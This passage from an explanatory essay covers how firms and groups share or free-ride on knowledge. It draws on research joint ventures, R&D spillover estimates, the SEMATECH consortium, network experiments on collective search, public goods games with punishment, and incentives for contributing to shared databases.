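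*Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) shows, however, that prices for customers can be lower when an industry splits into two rival ventures, each with its own joint budget, than when it forms a single venture.

Partners who meet to plan research may also start to fix prices. With a β of 0.8, net-makers who cooperated on both research and prices would do more research than those who cooperated only on research, finding savings of £8.5 each instead of £7.3. But they would charge £122.4 a net, which is more than the price before anyone did any research.

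Arrow thought that a monopolist has less reason to invent because he already makes a profit. Suppose an invention cuts the cost of these nets from £100 to £90. An inventor who can license it to a competitive industry for £10 a net earns £600 a day on 60 nets. A monopolist's daily profit rises from £900 to £1,225, so the invention is worth £325 a day to him. Arrow's comparison assumes that the inventor can collect the full fee. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, firms collect no fees, so when much of their knowledge leaks, a merger increases research by letting them keep more of the value of their research.

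### Measuring the two effects

A firm's research can help other firms by giving them useful knowledge, and hurt them by taking their customers. To measure these effects separately, economists need firms that use similar technology but sell to different customers, or the reverse. For example, a net-maker and a maker of climbing ropes may work with the same fibres but sell to different people, while a trap-maker sells to the same fishing crews as the net-maker but may use quite different materials.

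In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) measured how much pairs of American firms overlapped in the technologies they patented and in the industries where they sold. For each firm, they added up other firms' research twice, weighting it once by closeness in technology and once by closeness in the market. Good opportunities in a field could raise every firm's research and productivity together, so they also used changes in federal and state tax breaks, which alter research spending for other reasons. They concluded that research returns at least twice as much to society as to the firm that pays for it.

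Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended the data to 2015 and enlarged the sample from 705 firms to 1,985. They estimated that an extra dollar of research returns 58 cents a year to society and 14 cents a year to the firm that spends it. Their 2018 working paper, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, gives the calculation.

| Effect of an extra dollar of research | Cents a year | Counts towards |
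|---|---|---|
| The firm produces more from the same inputs | 3.5 | Both returns |
| The firm takes output from competitors | 10.1 | The firm's return only |
| Other firms produce more by using the knowledge | 54.2 | Society's return only |

About three quarters of what a firm earns from its research is business taken from competitors. Even so, other firms gain about five times as much from the knowledge the research produces as competitors lose in output.

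The calculation assumes that all firms are the same size and equally connected to one another, and that half of the value competitors lose comes from lower output and half from lower prices. The 54 cents depends on the finding that a firm's productivity is about 2.3% higher when other firms' research in related technologies is 10% higher. This figure rose slightly, to 2.8%, when Lucking and colleagues used only the variation in research spending that came from taxes. The estimated benefit to a firm's stock market value fell by two thirds in the same test, so good times in a field had probably inflated the original estimate. The estimated harm from competitors' research hardly changed.

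The original study estimated a higher private return, about 21 cents, and a return to society of 55 cents. Lucking and colleagues found no lasting change in the return to society between 1985 and 2015, although knowledge seems to have spread more strongly during the technology boom of 1995 to 2004.

These returns show that firms do less research than would be best for society, but not that firms cut their research when others do more, as free-riders usually would. In fact, a 10% increase in research by technologically related firms went with a 12.5% increase in a firm's own research as a share of its sales, and a 10% increase in competitors' research went with a 5.4% increase. Firms may need their own research to follow what others are doing, as Cohen and Levinthal argued, or they may be racing to keep up. New opportunities could also lead all of them to do more research at once, and these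 two figures, unlike the tests with taxes, don't rule that out.

Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Lia Sheer looked more directly at the decision itself in a 2021 study of scientific papers published by American companies between 1980 and 2015. They used patent citations to a company's papers to see whether the company or its rivals were using its science. Companies did more science when their own inventions drew on it and less when their rivals' inventions did. Both Arrow's argument and the net-maker model predict this pattern. A total for all spillovers hides it, because the total includes spillovers to firms that don't compete with the company, which the company has little reason to mind.

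Arrow's case for public funding has some newer support. Dyevre (2023) estimates that the decline in publicly funded research explains about a third of the slowdown in American productivity growth between 1950 and 2017. This estimate comes from a calibrated model of the whole economy, so it depends on the model's assumptions as well as on the measured spillovers. Dyevre also finds that smaller firms gained more from public research than larger ones. Smaller firms' own research benefits others less, which Bloom and colleagues attribute to these firms working in technological niches.

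### A consortium of chip-makers

In 1987, fourteen American chip-makers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded SEMATECH, a research consortium to improve how chips are made. It spent about $200 million a year, of which the US Department of Defense paid just under half. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) describes its rules and estimates its effect on members' research.

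Each member of SEMATECH had to contribute 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Without a compulsory contribution, members would have been tempted to pay little or nothing and rely on the others. The consortium also tried to keep outsiders from free-riding. For a year, equipment-makers could sell machines developed with its help only to members, and for two years only members could license its knowledge. SEMATECH suspended the restriction on equipment sales in 1991 after heavy criticism. It dropped the licensing rule too, but members could still get new equipment six to nine months before anyone else.

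Irwin and Klenow considered two possible effects of such a consortium. It might commit its members to research that each would otherwise leave to the others, which should raise their total spending. Or it might keep them from duplicating one another's research, which should lower their total spending.

Suppose each of the fourteen members has chip sales of $1 billion and contributes $10 million, and the government doubles the total to $280 million. If each dollar the consortium spends is worth 10 cents of a member's own research, every member gets the equivalent of $28 million in research. It can cut its own research spending by that amount without falling behind, which lowers its total spending, including the contribution, by $18 million.

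Irwin and Klenow compared members with non-members, using data on 71 firms from 1970 to 1993 and allowing for lasting differences between firms. They estimated that the consortium led its members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year. They concluded that it had mainly reduced duplicated research, and that the government therefore had no reason to subsidise it, because firms gain from avoiding duplication even without a subsidy.

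The estimate is shaky because only six of the fourteen founders were in the data and firms had chosen whether to join. If the consortium's work also led non-members to spend more, the comparison would make it look as though members had cut back. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a later assessment, calls the effect small and only marginally significant, and criticises the study's concepts and statistics. When Irwin and Klenow asked members about the effect on their total spending, only five replied. Three reported no effect and two reported a reduction.

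### Less duplication or more free-riding

Members of a consortium might spend less because they no longer repeat one another's experiments, or because each leaves the experiments to the others. Researchers can't distinguish between these causes using spending figures.

Results are more informative than spending. If members make as much progress as before with less money, they have probably cut waste. If progress slows, free-riding is more likely. Irwin and Klenow also looked at productivity and profits, but those findings were much less informative. Intel reportedly believed that it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production, in return for about $17 million a year. This is evidence that the research was useful, but not that members did enough of it.

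Firms can make steady progress even while they free-ride. When the net-makers with a β of 0.2 start to share everything but keep separate budgets, each cuts research spending by 70%, from £93 a day to £28. Their costs still fall by £7.5 a net, compared with £8.2 before, but a joint budget would have cut them by £17.1. An observer who didn't know this might conclude that the firms had got rid of a lot of waste at almost no loss.

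Knowing which projects the members dropped would therefore help, because a firm avoiding duplication would drop work that the consortium already does for it, while a free-riding firm would drop work that nobody has done yet and that would help the other members. Free-riding can also occur without showing up in anyone's budget. More than half of SEMATECH's technical staff were on loan from members, and a member could have met its obligations while keeping its best engineers at its own firm.

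In *R&D Spillovers through RJV Cooperation* (2022), Banal-Estañol, Duso and colleagues studied 185 American firms that took part in 458 research joint ventures between 1985 and 1999. Membership protected firms from some of the harm that competitors' research usually does. Members that competed with one another could spend less on research, and their market value rose compared with that of outsiders. Members also made better use of research by firms with similar technologies.

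Higher market value shows that the ventures benefited their owners, as one would expect if the partners had avoided duplication. But owners would also gain if the partners had called off a race that benefited customers, as the net-makers did when nothing leaked, or had begun to compete less on price. Distinguishing these explanations would require data on prices and the flow of inventions. Firms also choose whether to join. Banal-Estañol and colleagues correct for this, but their correction relies on assumptions about timing that they say are not really testable.

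Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara published better evidence on results in a 2002 study of government-sponsored Japanese consortia. They counted members' patents in each consortium's technologies before, during and after the project. Consortia did better when their members worked on similar technologies and so had more to learn from each other. They did somewhat worse when members competed in the same markets, and they were most effective in basic research. These results fit the theory, since basic research leaks to other firms the most and partners who don't compete lose no customers by helping each other.

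In an earlier study (1998), Branstetter and Sakakibara found that firms that often joined consortia spent more on research and got more patents out of it. That is hard to explain by free-riding, which should reduce spending. However, the government chose which projects to sponsor and may have favoured fields that were already promising.

### When imitation helps the inventor

In all these models, a firm does its research once. James Bessen and Eric Maskin argued in 2009 that imitation can raise an inventor's own profit when each invention builds on the one before. Like Stein's net-makers, the inventor benefits because a competitor who knows the latest idea may come up with the next. Unlike the net-makers, who could keep their ideas secret, the inventor can't prevent the competitor from copying.

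Suppose a software company can try to develop a new version of its program. An attempt costs 1 and succeeds 60% of the time. If nobody can copy the new version, it earns the company 10. If a competitor copies it, each of them earns 4, because competition lowers the price. The competitor can also make attempts, at the same cost and chance of success, and the company can copy the result. Each success makes a further version possible, but if nobody succeeds, the product line ends.

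| Expected profit of the company | Only one version possible | Each version can lead to another |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can copy, and only the company develops | 5.00 | 12.50 |
| Both develop and copy each other | 2.36 | 14.75 |

If there is only one version to develop, imitation halves the company's profit. If there is a sequence of versions, two developers have an 84% chance of reaching each next version, compared with 60% for one. Two developers therefore make 6.25 rounds of attempts on average, compared with 2.5 for one, which more than makes up for the smaller profit on each version.

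The sequence of versions also removes the incentive to free-ride. If only one version is possible and the company is trying to develop it, the competitor's expected profit is 2.40 if it waits to copy the version and 2.36 if it also tries to develop it, so it waits. In the sequence, a firm that sits out a single round has an expected profit of 11.25 instead of 14.75, because sitting out could end a series of versions it would have profited from.

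The result requires the competitor to have different ideas, because a second attempt at the same things adds nothing. Imitation must also leave each firm enough profit, which in this example means at least 3.6 of the 10. If each firm kept only 3, the company would be better off with protection. A protected company could do better still by licensing its program to the competitor and charging for improvements. Bessen and Maskin argue that such deals can fail because the company doesn't know the competitor's research costs and may ask for too much.

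An earlier version of their paper cited the American software industry. After courts strengthened patent protection for programs during the 1980s, research spending stagnated or fell in the firms and industries that patented most. Arrow's argument alone would predict a rise. But many other things changed in the computer industry in those years, so this is weak evidence that the patents caused the stagnation or decline.

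## How copying changes what a group knows over time

In Bessen and Maskin's example, a competitor who copies a program helps its inventor by having different ideas for the next version. But copying can also make people's ideas more alike. Copying spreads a good discovery to people who may improve it, but it also draws them away from what they would have tried instead.

Suppose the crews in the harbour can knit their nets in ten mesh sizes. The table shows how many boxes of fish a crew lands each day with each size.

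| Mesh size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes a day | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |

Researchers call a set of designs and their payoffs a landscape. This one has two peaks, at sizes 3 and 10. Size 10 is the best, but a crew using size 3 won't find it by making small changes, because sizes 2 and 4 both catch less.

Five crews each start with a size picked at random. After each season, a crew can move one size up or down if it would catch more that way. Crews that start at sizes 1 to 5 end up at size 3, and the others end up at size 10, so a crew on its own has a 50% chance of reaching the best size.

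| What the crews do | Average catch in the second season | Average catch in the end | Chance that anyone finds size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never copy | 7.8 | 10.5 | 97% |
| All copy the best net after one season, then adjust it | 9.6 | 10.3 | 44% |
| Adjust alone until they reach a peak, then copy the best net | 7.8 | 11.9 | 97% |

Crews that copy immediately have a much better second season. But a crew using a size 8 net, which lands 4 boxes, will give it up after seeing a neighbour land 9, even though size 8 is only two steps from the best size. The crews as a group end up doing slightly worse than if nobody had ever copied, because although they are still willing to adjust their nets, they all start from the same size.

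The third plan is the best for the group in the long run, but under it, the crew at size 8 has to accept a poor catch even though it can see a better net. That crew would rather copy that net and leave the unpromising sizes to somebody else.

### Fast and slow networks

*The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (Lazer and Friedman, 2007) simulated 100 agents searching a landscape with many peaks. Each agent copied the best solution among its contacts if that was better than its own. Otherwise it changed one feature of its own solution and kept the change if it helped. When every agent could see every other, the group improved quickly but got stuck on a mediocre solution. When agents could see only their nearest neighbours, the group improved more slowly but ended up with a better solution, because fairly good solutions spread slowly enough that distant agents had time to find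 others.

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, found the opposite with human players. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 searched a map for the best spot to drill for imaginary oil. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) describes the design in detail. The game lasted 15 rounds, and each player saw where three others drilled and what they earned. The experiments compared eight networks, with average distances between players of 2.2 to 3.9 links. Groups earned more in the networks with shorter distances, even though the map had several peaks.

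Part of the explanation is how people copy. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) reproduced both results with the same simulated task. Each agent considered copying either the highest-payoff solution or the most common one among three contacts, and switched only if that would improve its own payoff. Slow networks ended up with better solutions when agents followed the best contact, and fast networks did when agents followed the majority. A new solution must be fairly common before majority-followers consider it, so this rule preserves variety by itself, and a fast network makes up for the rule's slowness. On problems with several peaks, following the majority gave better final results than following the best contact in all ten networks. On problems with a single peak, every rule that combined copying with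 searching found the peak, and following the best contact was quickest.

Barkoczi and Galesic don't know which rule Mason and Watts's players used. According to He and colleagues, Mason and Watts explained their result by saying that people copied partially and imprecisely. A player who drills near a neighbour's spot rather than exactly on it learns about new ground. *Partial copying and the role of diversity in social learning performance* supports this explanation with simulations in which groups whose members copied only part of a solution kept more variety and did better across different networks and levels of difficulty.

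The results also depend on how success is measured. Mason and Watts's players earned money in every round, so a group that found a fairly good spot early could earn more than one that found a better spot late. *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014) notes that the networks did not differ significantly in how likely they were to find the best spot. In the harbour example with mesh sizes, crews that copy at once still lead in total catch after seven seasons, and the crews that waited overtake them in the eighth. Mason and Watts also gave every player just three contacts, so they never tested a group in which everyone sees everyone, the arrangement in which Lazer and Friedman's agents did worst.

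When people do copy the best solution they can see, experiments support Lazer and Friedman's finding. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran 16 competitions in which data scientists improved statistical models and adopted others' models only if they were better. The groups with slow networks consistently found better solutions.

A slow network can preserve variety only if the group has some to begin with. He and colleagues reran Mason and Watts's game with groups of 16 AI agents, all run by the same language model. By default, the agents tended to start in the centre of the map, and shorter network distances between them gave no significant advantage. The researchers then added one sentence telling each agent to pick its first spot at random. This raised the average payoff by more than three times the difference between the best and worst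 networks, and groups with shorter network distances now did better.

The best network also depends on whether people are looking for facts or theories. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2014), in *Facts and Figuring*, had groups of 16 solve a mystery like those in the board game Clue by gathering facts and proposing theories. In some networks, most of a player's contacts were also in contact with each other. Players in these clusters wasted fewer searches on facts that others had found, but they came up with fewer different theories. The clustered groups did best overall, though players in more clustered positions did no better than others in the same network.

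In *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson model groups whose members can work on a solution together as well as copy one another. In their model, groups that only copy often do worse than people working independently, but two members who collaborate can find improvements that neither would have found alone. Groups do better on slow networks when members mostly copy and on fast networks when they mostly collaborate.

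### Discoveries that have to be combined

Variety is more useful when the best solution combines several earlier ones. In *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation within Groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) had 144 students, in groups of six, mix ingredients into a remedy for an imaginary virus. The best remedies required two separate intermediate discoveries. In some groups, all six members could see each other's results throughout. The other groups were split into three pairs that exchanged members twice.

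None of the fully connected groups discovered the most complex remedies, while 58% of the partly connected ones did, according to ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016). There were 24 groups in all, so the 58% is presumably seven out of twelve. If how the groups were connected had made no difference, the chance of all seven successes being in partly connected groups would be about 1 in 440.

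Splitting a group into smaller ones can help it explore more than one line of work. Suppose six people can choose between two lines that look equally promising, and they switch to whichever succeeds first among those they can see. If everyone sees everything, all six soon work on the same line and nobody finishes the other. If they work in three separate pairs and each pair picks a line at random, there is a 75% chance that both lines get attention. The pairs must then exchange members to bring the work on the two lines together.

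Periods of separation can help even when there is nothing to combine. In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018), groups of three looked for the shortest route through a set of cities. Groups whose members always saw each other's routes had good average results but seldom found the shortest route. Groups whose members never saw each other's routes found the shortest one more often but did worse on average. Groups whose members saw each other's routes occasionally did well on both measures, and they improved most in the rounds when they saw each other's routes again after working apart. Occasional sharing is the third plan in the mesh table.

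The BaYaka, hunter-gatherers of the Congo Basin, live in scattered camps that sometimes exchange members. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports that the BaYaka in one study used 32 medicinal plants, and that no single person knew all of them. This is consistent with Derex and Boyd's laboratory result, but it doesn't show that the BaYaka would have found fewer remedies if they had lived together.

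Recent models suggest that no single level of connection is best. In *Technological progress and innovation cascades in Watts-Strogatz networks* (2026), replacing some local links with random ones lowers the maximum rate of progress when members have few contacts, but raises it when they have many. In *Overlap and Topology Shape Synergy in Collective Knowledge Integration*, Kim and Abe (2026) instead examine how much members' knowledge overlaps. In their model, two people who pool their knowledge gain the most new connections between ideas when the overlap is partial. With too little overlap, they have nothing to connect their ideas through, and with nearly complete overlap, neither has much to add.

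Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, let sharing depend on what each member already knows. Ten simulated players combined items to make new ones, such as water and fire to make steam, with up to 720 items to discover. A computer search guided by a language model looked for rules about which past attempts to show to whom. The best set of rules led to 37% more discoveries than standard arrangements such as fixed networks or visiting pairs. The advantage disappeared when Colas and colleagues sent the same number of messages between the same players at the same times but picked the contents at random. What was shared therefore mattered more than who was linked to whom. The simulated players could not withhold a discovery or stop searching, so the study doesn't show how such rules would work among selfish people.

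People also need to understand what they see, as the work on absorptive capacity suggested. In *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025) asked 1,243 people to invent things by combining items, working either alone or in groups whose members could see each other's inventions. When the items were pictures of familiar objects such as stones and branches, social learning and people's knowledge of the objects reinforced each other. When abstract symbols stood for the same items, people did no better than chance, even when they could learn from others.

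### Who ends up searching

The network can determine who searches as well as what they find. The economists Yann Bramoullé and Rachel Kranton studied this in *Public Goods in Networks* (2007), using a model in which each person benefits from their own searching and that of their direct contacts.

Suppose each crew wants 12 days' worth of test results and has no use for more, so it does only the testing its contacts haven't done. One crew is moored in the middle of the harbour and can see the tests of four others, while each of those four sees only the middle crew's tests. In one equilibrium, the middle crew tests for 12 days and the other four free-ride. In the other, each of the four tests for 12 days and the middle crew free-rides. Every crew gets the results it wants in both, but the first takes 12 days of testing in total and the second takes 48.

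The wasteful equilibrium, in which the four outer crews do all the testing, is the stable one. Suppose the middle crew is meant to do all 12 days of testing but does only 11. Each outer crew makes up the missing day, which gives the middle crew four days of results from its neighbours. It cuts its own testing to 8 days, so the others test for 4 days each. The middle crew now gets 16 days of results without testing, so it stops. When the outer crews do the testing, a small lapse by one of them changes nothing, because the middle crew still sees far more results than it needs. The crew with the most contacts therefore tends to become the free rider.

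A new contact can make matters worse. Take two villages, in each of which one crew tests for 12 days and three others watch it. If the two testing crews start to see each other's results, one of them can stop. The three crews that were watching it must then do their own tests, and the total rises from 24 days to at least 48. (This assumes that a crew's contacts see only its own tests, not what it has learned from others. If it passed everything on, 12 days of testing would be enough for everyone.)

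People can also respond to their network by choosing whether to share. *Optimal network structure for collective performance with strategic information sharing* (2026) models people who estimate the mix of coloured balls in a box and decide whether to show their samples to their contacts. The average error varies nonlinearly with the number of contacts, and the group does best with a particular number of them.

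Bramoullé and Kranton's model treats every day of testing as equally useful. In *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, the philosophers Erich Kummerfeld and Kevin Zollman (2016) considered what kind of work people choose. They simulated scientists who learn from each other's experiments and decide for themselves how often to try a method that currently looks inferior. Like the crews that could try a distant fishing ground, these scientists explored less than would have been best for the community. Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that encouraging risky and unpopular research would sometimes improve science. But the prospect of being first with a surprising result encourages real scientists to take risks, so the simulation can't show that they are too cautious.

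### When a copier contributes

Experiments that record who copies whom suggest that free-riding on information is common but often does less harm than expected. In *Human Collective Intelligence under Dual Exploration-Exploitation Dilemmas* (2014), Toyokawa and colleagues had people choose repeatedly among options of unknown value, while seeing how often other members of their group had chosen each. Many became "information scroungers", who left the exploring to others. The groups spent less time exploring but did better than people without such information, because they spent more time on the better options. This differs from Rogers' paradox, in which copying spreads until it brings no advantage. However, groups did worse when members could also see how others had rated the options, as in online reviews, than when they saw only how often each had been chosen.

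Copiers may also improve what they copy. Wisdom's (2010) dissertation, *Incentives, Innovation, and Imitation*, describes a series of experiments with a puzzle game. Each guess had several elements, some of which scored more or less in combination, and players could copy all or part of anyone else's guess. Players preferred to copy guesses that resembled their own or were becoming popular. They usually made small changes, and often copied to improve on another player's guess rather than to avoid searching. When the rules or the setting discouraged copying, the group generally did worse because its members made fewer of these successive improvements.

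Copying a design in parts is especially useful when the parts affect one another. In the simulations of *From Individual to Social Imitation* (2026), copying one successful peer worked best on simple problems. On harder ones, it was better to test parts of others' designs and adopt only those that helped. This testing accounted for most of the immediate gain. Drawing on many people became more important as problems grew, because one peer offered only about three different parts worth trying, while a shared catalogue offered 27 to 41.

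Whether a copier harms the group depends on what it would otherwise have done. When there are enough fish for everyone, the group loses only the searching the copier would have done.

If five crews search alone for a better mesh size and then share what they find, there is a 97% chance that one of them finds size 10. If one of the five waits and copies, the chance falls to 94%. Size 10 brings in 3 more boxes a day than size 3, so each crew catches about 0.09 fewer boxes a day on average when one crew copies. The copier could use the time it saves to work on better floats, which would add one box a day to everyone's catch. This would make up for the lost search if its chance of success were above about 9%. With only two crews, the chance of finding size 10 falls from 75% to 50% when one of them copies, and the copier would need a 75% chance of improving the floats. A copier therefore does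 more harm when few others are searching, or when it would have searched somewhere that nobody else will.

Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani observed both effects of copying in a field experiment published in 2015. The 733 participants competed to write the best program for a problem in computational biology. In some groups, they could see and reuse each other's programs during the contest. In others, everything stayed secret until the end.

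With early disclosure, fewer people took part and participants put in less effort, as one would expect with free-riding. But their programs were better on average, because participants concentrated on improving the approaches that worked best. The groups that worked in secret tried a wider range of approaches and produced more uneven results.

For this problem, copying more than made up for the effort it discouraged. But the contest lasted only two weeks, which favours a group that quickly settles on a good approach. It couldn't show whether the secret groups' wider search would have led to something better if they had shared their programs at the end and carried on.

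## Rules and rewards that raise contributions

The organisers of that contest could make people disclose their programs. Most groups cannot, and depend on what members choose to contribute. Economists have mainly used the linear public goods game to study how to raise voluntary contributions. In this game, each unit contributed returns more than one unit to the group as a whole but less than one unit to the contributor.

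### Why contributions decline

People who play this game for several rounds usually give fairly generously at first and little by the end. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) cites a survey of twelve experiments in which players contributed 40% to 60% of their money on average in the first round. In the last round, 73% of the 1,042 players contributed nothing.

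Most of the players may not have been selfish to begin with. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) asked 44 students in Zurich how many of their 20 tokens they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three members of their group. In each group, one member's answers determined that member's actual contribution, so everyone had a reason to answer honestly. Half of the students were what economists call conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more. Another 30% would give nothing whatever the others did, and 14% roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as the others' average rose further.

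Most conditional cooperators planned to give a little less than the others, and Fischbacher and colleagues suggest that this bias and the presence of free riders together explain the decline. Suppose a group has one free rider and three cooperators, who each give 90% of what the other three members averaged in the round before. If the cooperators start at 10 tokens each, they give 6 in the second round, 3.6 in the third and 2.2 in the fourth. If the fourth member were a cooperator too, all four would still give 7.3 in the fourth round. By that round, the free rider lowers the group's contributions much more by discouraging the others than by keeping his own tokens.

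### Punishing free riders

Fehr and Gächter tested whether the cooperators could keep contributions up if they could punish free riders. In their experiment, 112 students played in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and the same returns as in the first section's example. They played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each member had contributed and could assign punishment points to one another. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings in that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4 and ten cost 30.

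| | Average contribution, all rounds | Average contribution, last round |
|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout, no punishment | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Same group throughout, punishment | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| New group each round, no punishment | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| New group each round, punishment | 11.5 | 12.3 |

Contributions jumped as soon as players could punish each other and dropped as soon as they no longer could. Players mainly punished those who gave less than the others, and the further someone's contribution fell below the average, the more punishment points they received.

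People can also free-ride by leaving punishment to others. In the groups that changed every round, a player who paid to punish a free rider would never meet that person again, so only strangers would benefit if the free rider reformed. A selfish player would therefore never punish in these groups, but the students did. Fehr and Gächter think they acted out of anger. They asked 33 other students to imagine a group in which one member gave 2 and the rest gave between 14 and 18. The median student rated their anger at that member as 6 out of 7.

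A small punishment can make free-riding less profitable than contributing. If three members contribute all 20 tokens and the fourth contributes nothing, the free rider earns 44 tokens, compared with 32 if he had contributed all of his. If each of the others assigns him one punishment point, he keeps only 30.8. The group loses 16.2 tokens to the punishment, 13.2 from him and 3 from the others. If he contributes everything from then on, the group earns 12 more tokens per round and recovers the loss within two rounds.

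The groups in the experiment also lost from punishment at first and gained from it later. In the first round, they earned about 40% less with punishment than without it. Groups that stayed together were ahead by the fourth round and earned about 20% more in the last round. Groups whose members changed every round took nine rounds to get ahead.

Whether punishment is worthwhile depends heavily on the setting. For *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) ran 360 versions of the game with 7,100 people, varying 14 features such as group size, the number of rounds and whether members could talk. Punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% but lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everybody contributes everything. In a second set of experiments,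 earnings fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a drop just short of statistical significance.

The results behind these averages varied widely. In the second set, punishment raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81 in one version of the game and lowered them from 0.72 to 0.40 in another. The best single predictor of its effect was whether members could communicate. Punishment may also have helped less here because people contributed 73% even without it, compared with 38% in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups.

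Free riders may also take revenge. Fehr and Gächter's players never learned who had punished them. When the economist Nikos Nikiforakis let players strike back, in an experiment published in 2008, they retaliated against about a quarter of punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish, and the groups earned less than groups without punishment. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the game in 16 cities and reported the same year that players in some cities also heavily punished people who contributed more than they did.

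### From tokens to discoveries

In these games, everyone can see how many tokens each member gave, and all tokens are worth the same. Crews in a harbour can't judge each other's contributions so easily, because a crew that reports no discovery may not have searched, may be withholding what it found, or may have searched hard without luck. If the others punish crews that report nothing, they will sometimes punish a crew that was only unlucky, and a free rider can escape punishment by reporting something worthless.

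A harbour gains nothing by expelling crews that only copy, because copying a discovery doesn't use it up. The threat of expulsion is useful only against crews that could have contributed. Carrying it out deprives the expelled crews of the others' discoveries without benefiting anyone else.

Rewards, however, achieve more when the contribution is knowledge. In the token game, a selfish member loses 0.6 on each unit contributed, so a payment of slightly more than 0.6 is enough to make that member contribute. In a group of four, this payment produces a total benefit of 1.6. If the unit is a discovery worth 0.4 to each of 100 crews, the same payment produces a total benefit of 40.

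### Databases that members fill themselves

Researchers have studied such rewards with shared databases, where members can enter what they know for others to use. Contributors already have the information they enter, so only the others benefit from it. Connolly, Thorn and Heminger (2015) point out in *Discretionary databases as social dilemmas*, a chapter first published in 1992, that contributing may also require money or effort, embarrass the contributor or give away a competitive advantage. Each member then does best to withhold information, regardless of what the others do, and the database stays empty.

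In 1987 Brian Thorn and Terry Connolly reported experiments in which people shared less when contributing cost more and when the group was larger. Other experiments have given the effect of group size little support. *Limitations of Participation*, by Cress and Kimmerle, describes an experiment in which people entered 32% of their results in groups of six and 38% in groups of fifty, a difference that could easily be chance. *Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (1991) reports that experiments with 4 to 100 players contradicted the common view that larger groups are worse at providing public goods.

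Cress and Kimmerle's participants earned money by working out results. They could also enter these results in a database, but that took time they could have spent earning more. In a second phase, each result in the database saved the others from working it out. In experiments published with Friedrich Hesse in 2006, Cress and Kimmerle added a bonus that depended on how much others used a person's entries.

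A bonus paid per use gives people a reason to enter what many others need. Suppose a crew would have to give up 10 to write down how it rigs a net, and each crew that needs the instructions would save 3. If eight crews need them, those crews save 24 in total, and a bonus of 2 per use gives the writer 16. If only two crews need them, they would save just 6, and the writer would get 4, which is too little to make writing them worthwhile. A flat bonus of 12 per entry would encourage crews to write both kinds. Cress and Martin likewise find, in a game-theoretic model, that a bonus covering the contributor's cost can pay for itself if enough people need the contribution.

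The bonuses in the experiment raised contributions, but less than Cress and Kimmerle had expected. The high bonus was more than the cost of making an entry, so people who maximised their earnings would have entered everything they could.

Some cheaper measures also helped. People contributed more when the experimenters recommended a higher number of entries. They also contributed more when they saw other members contributing a lot, which suggests that people are conditional cooperators when they share information too. They contributed 64% of their results when the database's graph showed the running total, which can only rise, and 52% when it showed the number for each period.

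*A Motivational Model for Resolving Social Dilemmas in Discretionary Databases* (Kalman, Fulk and Monge, 2000) describes two payment arrangements that Connolly and colleagues tested, both of which increased contributions. In one, users paid the contributor for each item they retrieved. In the other, the whole group received a small bonus that depended on how well its members did in a later task using the database.

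As Arrow argued, charging for knowledge keeps some people from using it. If the net-rigging instructions cost 2 to read, a crew that would save only 1 won't read them. The group bonus avoids this problem, but in theory it shouldn't work well, because each contributor gets only a small part of what their entry adds to the bonus. Connolly and colleagues thought it worked because it made people identify with the group.

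Kalman and colleagues doubt that individual rewards do much to produce new ideas, because a manager can specify which sources to consult and how to check a figure but can't describe a discovery that nobody has made. They propose that people will contribute of their own accord if they identify with the organisation and believe that their own entries to a shared database make a difference, that their colleagues can make the database succeed, and that its success will benefit the organisation. Their model multiplies these four factors, so appeals to loyalty achieve nothing if staff think that nobody will read what they write.

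*A Test of the Individual Action Model for Organizational Information Commons* reports on a survey of 781 employees at three technology companies. How much people retrieved from their company's internal website, and how much they thought they gained from sharing, predicted how much they contributed. Retrieval may predict contribution because people who use a database learn what it lacks, or because some jobs involve more of both.

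### Paying people who would rather not contribute

*Incentivizing free riders improves collective intelligence in social dilemmas* (Tchernichovski, Frey and colleagues, 2023) reports that paying for every contribution in an online game, good or bad, attracted good ones rather than the bad ones that might be expected. Players collected coins on a group of islands and travelled between them on nine types of ferry. Faster ferries left more time for collecting coins, but players had to find out which were fast. At each crossing they chose between two types and could see the average rating of each. Afterwards they could rate the ferry they had taken.

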